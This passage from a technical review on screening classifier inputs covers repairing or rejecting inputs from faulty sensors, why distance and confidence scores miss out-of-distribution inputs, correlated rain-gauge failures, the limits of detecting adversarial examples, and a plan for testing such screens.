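In the last row, 79% of the detections were false, and coverage still held. The table does not show the harm from false detections, because an interval can always reach its coverage by being wide. An average input in this simulation had one or two corrupted values, so the detector must have also discarded about six good ones. The values in each input were independent of one another, so the remaining values could not make up for the good ones that were lost.

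An operator can estimate how reliable a classifier is after a repair by replacing the same columns in a set of labelled clean examples and measuring how often the classifier is still right. If it is right 95% of the time with all its readings and 70% of the time with the two failed readings replaced, the operator can expect the repaired answer to be right about 70% of the time.

### Zero, the mean or the last reading

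The simplest replacements are zero, the sensor's average and its last good reading, none of which requires reference examples at run time. Several benchmarks from 2026 compare such replacements, though mostly on models that predict numbers.

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) test models that estimate a quantity, such as tyre temperature or heart rate, from other sensors. They simulate ten kinds of fault on nine data sets, one sensor at a time. They also test replacing the faulty sensor's signal with its average from the training data, assuming a perfect detector has identified the sensor.

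The table shows results for one transformer, trained in two ways. Each figure is the model's error divided by its own error on clean data. For the third column, the researchers removed a random set of sensors from every training example, so the model learned to work with sensors missing.

| What happens to one sensor | Ordinary training | Training with dropped sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Readings cut off above and below a limit | 1.19 | 1.02 |
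| Occasional outliers | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Noise | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Constant offset | 2.28 | 1.75 |
| Stuck at one value | 2.53 | 1.73 |
| Replaced by its average | 1.72 | 1.03 |

Replacing a faulty sensor's readings does not always help the model with ordinary training. It reduces the error if the sensor is stuck or has a large offset, but a sensor with occasional outliers is more useful than no sensor. Averaged over all ten faults and all severities, leaving the fault alone gave a ratio of 1.716, and replacing the readings gave 1.718. A detector that triggers a replacement at the first sign of a fault can therefore make the predictions worse, even if it is right about the fault.

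Training with dropped sensors removes almost all of the extra error from replacing a sensor's values, but it makes the model less accurate when no sensor is broken. Its error on clean data was about 27% higher on average, and 75% higher for heart rate. On these averages, the ordinary model is the better choice unless a sensor's values need replacing in roughly 40% or more of inputs. The training removed about half of the sensors from a typical example, and removing fewer might raise the error on clean data less. An operator could also keep both models and switch to the one trained with dropped sensors only after a sensor has failed.

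*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) compares all three simple replacements. The models predict the electric current in a fusion experiment a tenth of a second ahead, and a predicted drop sets off an alarm that the plasma is about to collapse. When half of all readings were missing at random, inserting zeros raised the error of a recurrent network by 57%. Repeating the last good reading instead brought the error back to its normal level.

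The ranking of the fill methods changed when the most recent readings were missing, which is likely just before a collapse. With the last half of the time window missing, filling the gap with the average gave an even larger error than filling it with zeros. But the average looked best for raising alarms. With the last quarter of the window missing, the network raised an alarm before all 50 collapses when the gap was filled with the average, before 48 when it was filled with the last reading, and before none when it was filled with zeros.

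The perfect score is suspect because the same network caught only 26 of the 50 collapses when all sensors were working. The repair itself is probably setting off alarms. Gupta could not measure false alarms because all 50 test runs ended in a collapse, so an alarm that always sounded would also have scored 50. The study is also small, with 200 training runs and one trained copy of each model.

Holding the last reading also works only for a limited time, because a held reading is the same as the output of a stuck sensor. This hardly matters for a gap of a few milliseconds, but it may matter a great deal for a camera, since the robot-control models that Suh and colleagues tested did worse with a frozen image than with a black one. The system should at least stop holding a value after a fixed time and treat the sensor as lost.

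Training a model on simulated faults improves robustness more reliably on some datasets than on others. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on simulated faults related to the ones in the test. This reliably made the models more robust on road-traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did the most damage. On air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise did the most damage, it helped in some repeated training runs and hurt in others.

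### When a better estimate stops helping

An estimate made from the other readings adds no information about the input. It only puts the information in those readings into a form the classifier can use. Repairing the input therefore cannot make a system more accurate than a good classifier trained without the missing readings. How close the system gets to that limit depends on both the classifier and the estimates.

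Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much more accurate estimates of missing values improve predictions. They used 19 regression data sets from which they deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random. Better estimates improved the predictions of a simple neural network but barely helped XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. They helped every model less when it also received a marker for each replaced value. When missing values are replaced with the average, a flexible model can learn that a value exactly equal to the average was probably missing, and then the quality of the estimate hardly matters.

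*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports similar results for a task of recognising letters from a table of measurements. With XGBoost as the classifier, the best estimates of the missing values improved accuracy by only 0.3% over the worst. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, benefited from every kind of imputation.

But both papers retrained the predictor on imputed data. A screen in front of a finished classifier can't do that, and the classifier wasn't trained on inputs with averages in place of readings. Friedjungová, Vašata and Jiřina (2019), in *Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy*, tested this harder case. They trained six kinds of classifier on complete data, then removed whole columns from the test data and filled them with estimates. On some data sets, accuracy fell by less than 1% with half of the columns replaced.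 On others, it fell by 1% to 2% with a tenth of the columns replaced and by about 10% with half.

The estimation method did matter here. Linear regression and a related iterative method usually did best, and averaging the five nearest neighbours was almost always the worst. The more accurate classifiers also lost more accuracy.

The difference between the data sets comes largely from how well the columns predict one another, and an operator can measure this in advance on clean data. Friedjungová and colleagues use the multiple correlation coefficient ρ between one column and the best linear combination of the others. The typical error of a linear estimate, as a share of the column's normal spread, is

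$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The estimate is off by about a fifth of the column's normal spread when ρ = 0.98, but by nine-tenths when ρ = 0.44, where the column's average would do nearly as well. If the important columns have a ρ near 0.44, no linear method will restore them.

Filling in missing values is harder still when the proportion missing differs between training and use. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, trained classifiers on 36 data sets with 10% or 30% of the values missing, then tested them with between 10% and 70% missing. Five standard methods, from column averages to a pretrained network, all reached 69% to 70% of the accuracy that complete data gave, so the sophisticated methods gained nothing over the simple ones. A classifier that is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 63% of the time.

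Salvador and colleagues got 82% by training the estimates and the classifier together, so that the estimates improved classification even if they didn't match the missing values. This helped only when many more values were missing in use than in training. With 30% missing in training and 50% in use, accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than with the best standard method. With 10% missing in training and 30% in use, it was 1.5 points lower. Some of the gain may have come from the classifier learning to cope with estimates, as in the training with dropped sensors.

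They also found that the error of the estimates predicted the classifier's accuracy poorly, with rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.32. The digit experiment shows the same pattern: the repairs by Ozkan and colleagues brought the damaged pictures at most 12% closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, but at similar settings they recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy. An operator choosing between methods should compare the classifier's accuracy after repair and pay little attention to how closely the restored values match the originals.

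### Choosing between repair and rejection

Repair makes most sense when an input has many readings with overlapping information, each of which occasionally fails. The screen can then locate a faulty reading and use the others to replace it. Because the readings overlap, replacing a good one by mistake does little harm. The case for repair is stronger if the classifier was trained on data with missing values, or if rejecting the input would mean a second trip to a clinic.

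Damage to the whole input, such as a black frame or a recording with the wrong sampling rate, is a reason to reject it. So is a fault in the one reading that decides the answer. Sensors that fail together are also a reason to reject, because their readings can't replace each other, however well they agree when both are working. Gupta found two instruments in the fusion experiment whose gaps coincided in every sampled run because both started recording on the same trigger.

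The system should also reject inputs from unseen classes, and repairing these inputs is dangerous. The replacement values come from clean examples of known classes, so each replaced part makes the unfamiliar object look more like a known class. Screening the repaired input again will not reveal this, because the copied values are normal by construction. The system should therefore keep the original input, record which values it replaced, and base any decision to reject on the original.

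For the remaining cases, the same rejection rule applies, using the error rate after repair instead of the ordinary one. The classifier was wrong on about 19% of the damaged digits before repair and about 6% after. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the operator should reject when the error rate is above 10%, which means rejecting the damaged digits unless they have been repaired.

False alarms can still undo the benefit when damage is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures are damaged and the method alters 10% of the clean ones, the lower end of the range at which it worked well on digits. Repairing the 100 damaged pictures gains about 13 correct answers, but the method also overwrites parts of 990 clean pictures. If that lowers the classifier's accuracy on them by more than about 1.3 percentage points, the operator would do better to leave every picture unaltered.

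## Corrupted and unfamiliar inputs that distance tests miss

Rejection and repair only happen after an input is flagged, so neither helps with a bad input whose anomaly score is in the normal range. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. If a dog's feature vector lies in the middle of the cats' feature vectors, any threshold low enough to flag the dog also flags most of the cats.

Li and colleagues argue that such misses occur because the scores don't measure what the operator wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training examples, and a confidence score measures how sure the classifier is of its choice of label. Out-of-distribution inputs often have large distances and low confidence, but not always.

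Confidence scores can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is appropriately low. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these clean photographs from photographs of unseen classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. When a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

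Li and colleagues identify two reasons distance scores fail. The features of clean and OOD inputs can overlap, and where they differ, the difference can be too small a part of the total distance to matter.

### Overlapping features

Li and colleagues' clearest example is a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' feature vectors fell almost entirely among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and here any feature that distinguishes a furry animal from an aeroplane and a truck is enough to recognise a cat.

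To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" that has information no real screen would have:

1. Compute the feature vectors of clean ImageNet photographs and of photographs from one OOD set.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using the correct answer for each photograph.
3. Measure its AUROC on photographs that it was not trained on.
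4. Count one minus this AUROC as irreducible error.

If a classifier trained on both clean and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can't separate them, a screen that has only clean examples presumably can't either. Li and colleagues tested such an oracle classifier on four ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, and it still confused some clean and OOD photographs on the harder sets.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a straight boundary. Suppose there is one feature, the two classes have values −1 and 1, and all OOD inputs have value 0. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, but distance to the nearest class mean separates the groups perfectly. A straight boundary usually does much better with hundreds of features, so the oracle is a reasonable estimate but not a proven limit. It also uses only the final feature vector. Features from an earlier layer may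 still separate cats from dogs, which is one reason to combine scores from several layers, as Raghuram and colleagues do.

### Useful directions lost among irrelevant ones

The second cause is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an OOD input is five standard deviations from the class mean in one direction and ordinary in every other. That is an extreme deviation, and it adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But with 1,024 features, the squared distances of clean inputs average 1,024 and have a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 25 is easily lost. For Gaussian features, the results would be:

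| Directions included in the distance | AUROC | Miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unusual one | above 0.999 | 0.1% |
| The unusual one and 31 others | 0.96 | 20% |
| The unusual one and 1,023 others | 0.65 | 86% |

Li and colleagues measured this effect on the same four networks. They found the directions in which the clean and OOD features, taken together, varied most, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

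Choosing these directions requires examples of the OOD inputs, which an operator doesn't normally have. A choice made for one kind of OOD input also doesn't carry over to another. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes, improved detection on that set but made detection much worse on textures and on photographs of wild species. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant variation using only clean data, but on the transformers it gave little or no improvement over the plain distance.

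The result is more encouraging for known faults. An operator who can simulate a fogged lens, for example, can look for the directions in which fog moves the feature vectors and build a second score from them. The operator should also keep the general score, because a score specialised for fog may be worse than no score at all for detecting anything else.

### Whether larger pretrained networks solve the problem

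The dog example used a small network with three classes. A network trained on a very large and varied dataset has to learn many more features, and some of these may separate clean inputs from inputs that are OOD for the later classifier.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley and Culbertson (2026) tested two detection scores on 59 combinations of network and task, using pretrained image and text networks that they left unchanged. One score was the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the clean features, without class labels. The other used a small generative model to estimate whether a feature vector was typical of its surroundings. They found that the features already contained enough structure for accurate detection, and that the choice of score mattered less as the networks grew.

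Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps but found that the improvement is slow. They tested twelve networks, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on unlabeled internet images. Even DINOv2's features left an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the top-probability score missed 56% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs on DINOv2, compared with 77% on ResNet-50.

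Some of the reported benefit of pretraining comes from the choice of test images. ImageNet-OOD consists of photographs from the larger version of ImageNet, so a network pretrained on that version has already seen the classes that are supposed to be new to it. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for such networks, while their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet hardly changed.

Adapting a pretrained network to a particular task can also undo the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD sets. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers an explanation for classifiers trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays. Features that distinguish an X-ray from a holiday photograph don't help to tell one disease from another, so training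 discards them, even if the network started with them. A pretrained network without this extra training keeps them, but it may lack the finer features needed to notice an unseen disease in an otherwise normal X-ray.

This suggests using two sets of features when there is enough compute. An unmodified pretrained network can screen for inputs from outside the domain, and the classifier's own features can screen for unfamiliar cases within it. Each screen adds false alarms, so the two thresholds have to be set together to keep the combined false-alarm rate within the chosen limit.

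### Normalised features and changes to training

Normalising feature vectors greatly improved the Mahalanobis score in the comparison by Müller and Hein. Normalisation removes one irrelevant quantity, the length of the vector, but it can't separate two inputs with the same feature vector, because their normalised vectors are also the same. The normalised score still missed 43% of the NINCO photographs on average.

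Changing the training is more promising in principle because it can add missing features. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data. Detection improved on most sets of unseen classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the added images. But accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by over 10%. This makes outlier exposure a poor choice for a system that mostly faces blur and noise, because the classifier would misclassify or reject inputs it would otherwise have got right.

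A classifier can also be given an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two known classes. The extra label works only for things similar to the examples, so it suits faults that the operator can photograph in advance.

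Flagging inputs on which several networks disagree has a different limitation. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the best classifier, which shrinks as clean training data accumulate, but training on more pictures of cats and trucks doesn't make the classifier less likely to encounter dogs. Li and colleagues found that a simple version of this approach got worse at detection with more training data, approaching the performance of a single network.

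### Models of how likely an input is

A generative model trained on clean data can estimate how likely each input is under the clean distribution. The best rejection rule uses the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, which also requires the input's likelihood under the faulty distribution. A model of clean inputs doesn't provide this second likelihood, and an input that is unlikely among clean inputs can be even less likely among faulty ones.

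A more accurate model of clean data can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, clean inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from an equally wide one centred on 2. A perfect model of the clean data rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, although 2 is far more common among OOD inputs, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred on a huge negative number rates larger numbers as more anomalous and reaches 0.92, the highest AUROC possible for these two distributions.

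The same thing happened with real features. The Mahalanobis score is a simple generative model with one Gaussian per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix for ResNet-50 with one that treats all directions equally. As the model's fit to clean ImageNet features worsened, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a large image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of wild species fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies despite never having been trained on them.

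The likelihood a model assigns to an input also depends on how finely the model describes the data. Suppose the clean data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any dog one-hundredth the likelihood of any cat. Both are normal inputs, so this difference doesn't help an operator who is looking for other animals.

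These failures don't rule out every score based on a generative model. Signal in the Noise worked well on the damaged brain recordings by checking whether an input was typical instead of how probable it was. Li and colleagues point out that such checks depend on a choice of what counts as typical. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, for instance, a vector of zeros has a very unusual length, but the average of its entries is ordinary. The choice in Signal in the Noise evidently suited those EEG faults, but only tests on other faults can show whether it suits them too.

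### Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs

All this concerns whether an input is OOD, but an operator may care more about whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Many systems accept confident answers without review, including the wrong ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies confident errors on known classes, using photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, drawings of familiar objects, and natural photographs that are hard for classifiers.

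Confidence misses some errors because it reduces the whole feature vector to one number. The vision transformer in the main experiments has 768 features. For any given input, confidence changes fastest in one direction, and a small move in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged. A confidence test can therefore barely detect damage that moves the feature vector that way, however unusual the resulting vector is.

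A distance score should notice such a move, but ordinary distance scores turned out to be poor at finding errors. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over 77 test conditions for each network:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
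| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, both Mahalanobis scores do worse than chance, so they tend to rate wrong answers as more normal than right ones. Normalising barely changes this. So the formula with the best record on unseen ImageNet classes can be unsuitable for catching errors on corrupted pictures of known classes.

Shin and Kim's method, Canary, adds a different kind of distance to confidence:

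1. Take the training examples that the classifier gets right, find the 512 directions in which their feature vectors vary most, and remove those directions. What remains is mostly variation that the classifier doesn't use to separate its classes.
2. Measure the distance from the new input's remaining features to its 100th nearest neighbour among training examples of the predicted class.
3. Rank this distance and the classifier's confidence among those of correctly answered validation examples, much as a conformal p-value does.
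4. Combine the logarithms of the two ranks in a weighted sum, with 70% to 95% of the weight on confidence. The weight comes from clean validation data, so the method needs no examples of faults.

The second step compares the input only with the class the classifier chose. If a damaged picture of a wolf gets the label "sofa", it may still be close to many training pictures of wolves, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour score would pass it. Its distance from the training pictures of sofas could reveal the error.

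Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. By that measure, Canary matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 cases, and the three losses were negligible. Most of the gains were also small. On the three networks in the table, AUROC rose by less than 0.01. The improvement was largest where confidence was weakest, so an operator can predict from clean data whether the extra score is worth adding. Canary needs only about 0.6 gigabytes of stored features and 50 microseconds per image.

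Canary can't detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class. The dogs among the cats are an extreme example, since the classifier predicts "cat" and the nearest cats are close by. Detecting that error requires information beyond those features, such as the output of another network or data from a second sensor.

### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor helps only if it is still working. The usual way to check a sensor without a reference instrument is to compare it with nearby sensors, but this check fails when a dust storm blocks them all.

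*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies this problem in rain gauges. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so no test on that gauge alone can detect the fault. The zero is suspicious if neighbouring gauges record rain, but if they are blocked too, the readings agree and look like a dry day.

A small example from the dissertation has five rain gauges, two of them blocked. The rule is to suspect a gauge that reads zero while both of its assigned neighbours record rain.

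| Gauge | State | Rain on day 1 | Neighbours | Their readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blocked | 0 mm | B, C | 0 and 5.1 mm |
| B | blocked | 0 mm | A, D | 0 and 2.4 mm |
| C | working | 5.1 mm | A, E | 0 and 3.3 mm |
| D | working | 2.4 mm | A, B | 0 and 0 mm |
| E | working | 3.3 mm | A, C | 0 and 5.1 mm |

The rule misses both blocked gauges because each has the other as a neighbour. If it also flagged unexpectedly high readings, it would flag D, which works correctly but has two blocked neighbours.

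Tematelewo's remedy is to judge all the gauges together and look for the smallest set of faults that would explain every disagreement. At least one of A and C must be faulty, at least one of A and E, and at least one of B and D. D's reading also makes sense only if D is faulty or both A and B are. The smallest sets that meet all these conditions are A and B, and A and D. Since a blocked gauge reports no rain and D reported some, the answer is A and B.

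The exact search worked poorly on real networks, but a gradual version did better. It starts by giving every gauge full weight, predicts each reading from the others, and lowers the weight of gauges whose readings don't fit the predictions. It then predicts again with the new weights. Working gauges around a blocked cluster first expose the blocked ones at its edge. Once those have less weight, the blocked gauges further in begin to stand out.

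Tematelewo tested these methods on 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya by replacing real rainfall readings with zeros. The table shows the average number of days before an alarm, for the best method of each type, when the method misses 5% of blocked gauges and keeps false alarms at or below 20%. (The dissertation defines the false-alarm figure in one chapter as the share of alarms that are false and in another as the share of working gauges flagged.)

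| Position of the blocked cluster | Method | 2 gauges | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, inside the network | one gauge at a time | 50 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| | joint | 56 | 43 | 48 | 44 |
| Oklahoma, at the edge | one gauge at a time | 40 | 53 | 36 | 48 |
| | joint | 45 | 39 | 47 | 46 |
| Kenya, inside the network | one gauge at a time | 45 | 63 | 49 | 87 |
| | joint | 47 | 62 | 63 | 128 |
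| Kenya, at the edge | one gauge at a time | 66 | none | none | none |
| | joint | 44 | 74 | none | none |

"None" means that no method met both limits, however long the wait. A cluster of blocked gauges inside the network has working gauges on every side, and even the simpler methods can detect it. At the edge of the sparse Kenyan network, all the simpler methods failed when three gauges were blocked, and the joint methods also failed when four were.

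Joint reasoning helps with large clusters inside a network, but the simpler methods were usually faster for small ones. With eight blocked gauges inside the Oklahoma network, the best joint method took 35 days to raise an alarm and the best simpler method took 54. Tematelewo therefore recommends running both and raising an alarm if either does, although this also combines their false alarms.

Comparing sensors within a group can't detect a fault that affects them all equally. If fog covers all of a car's cameras, their images will still be consistent with one another. Detecting it requires a reference that the fault doesn't affect. Oklahoma's operators, for example, compare their gauge readings with rainfall estimates from weather radar.

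### Deliberate attacks

Unlike a natural fault, a person who wants to cause an error can adapt to the screen. Raghuram and colleagues note that most detection methods fail against someone who knows how the defence works. A high detection rate on known types of attack is therefore weak evidence of security. For example, *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that its detector caught 96% of manipulated pictures, but the detector had not yet been tested against an opponent who knew about it.

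Detection looks as if it should be easier than classification, since the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose that a classifier with a reject option labels an original input correctly, and that for every altered version within a distance ε it either gives the right label or rejects. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label for every alteration up to ε/2:

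1. If the system accepts the input, use its label.
2. If the system rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system never accepts an input that close with a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε.

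This construction can be used to check whether a claim is plausible, but it isn't a practical way to build a robust classifier because the search in the second step is far too slow to run on a real network. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and worked out what classifier each would imply. Twelve of those classifiers would have been much more robust than any known at the time. The 2018 Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, where the best known classifier reached 59%. The method of Raghuram and colleagues, which they had tested against an opponent who knew about it, implied at least 56% accuracy, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

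Either the work in these papers amounted to an unreported breakthrough in classification, or its tests were too weak. Tramèr considers the second more likely, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. The theorem doesn't rule out using slow computation to make classifiers much more robust, but Tramèr knows of no way to do that. The theorem is also no argument against screening for dirty lenses and broken sensors. But an operator who expects deliberate attacks shouldn't rely on a distance test for protection, and should have security specialists who know the whole system test it.

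### A test plan

No test on clean data can show what a screen misses, so the operator has to test it on bad inputs. The miss rate for each fault, at the threshold in use, is the measurement that matters. A screen can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most bad inputs. Li and colleagues found that the top-probability score missed an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs across 14 networks and three OOD sets when the threshold flagged 5% of clean inputs.

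Each expected fault needs several severities, from barely visible to complete. The most harmful level is often in the middle, where the damage is serious enough to cause errors but not serious enough to set off the alarm. With invented figures for a blurred camera, the results might look like this:

| Blur | Miss rate | Accuracy on the missed inputs | Blurred inputs that get a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
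| Slight | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Severe | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

The slight blur has the highest miss rate, but those misses do little harm because the classifier still handles the inputs well. The moderate blur does the most harm, as shown in the last column, which is the miss rate multiplied by the error rate on the missed inputs. A test with only slight and severe blur would wrongly suggest that the screen works well.

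The operator should hold out some fault types when choosing the score, its settings and the threshold. Otherwise the test repeats the mistake of picking the best directions for one OOD set and assuming they work for others. With six simulated faults, the operator can tune the screen on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each has been left out once. Testing on a seventh fault, unused until every choice is final, gives a fairer estimate of how well the screen will detect the next unexpected fault. For unseen classes, the operator should also check that the pretraining data didn't include them.

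The plan should also include simple synthetic inputs. For a camera, these include black, white and single-colour frames, random noise and a frozen image. A frozen image has to be tested as a sequence, because each frame looks normal on its own. For other sensors, the equivalents are a constant value, a row of zeros and swapped channels. The plan should also include filtered signals, because the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on one of the EEG faults.

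Systems with several sensors need tests in which groups of sensors fail together. Each group should share a likely cause of failure, such as a power supply, cable or patch of weather, and the groups should include sensors at the edge of the network as well as in the middle. Testers should enlarge the groups until the screen stops working, so that the operator knows how many simultaneous failures the screen can handle.

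The number of independent examples limits what any of these tests can establish. If a screen catches all of 59 independent examples of a fault, its miss rate for that fault is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for false alarms. Simulated versions of one photograph, like frames from one drive, are not independent. Even a few real examples from maintenance records are valuable, because a simulated fault may leave out whatever makes the real one hard to detect.

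The operator has to rerun the tests whenever the classifier changes. Further training can improve the classifier's accuracy while removing the features the screen depends on, and the false-alarm rate won't reveal the loss if the operator has recalibrated the threshold on clean data.
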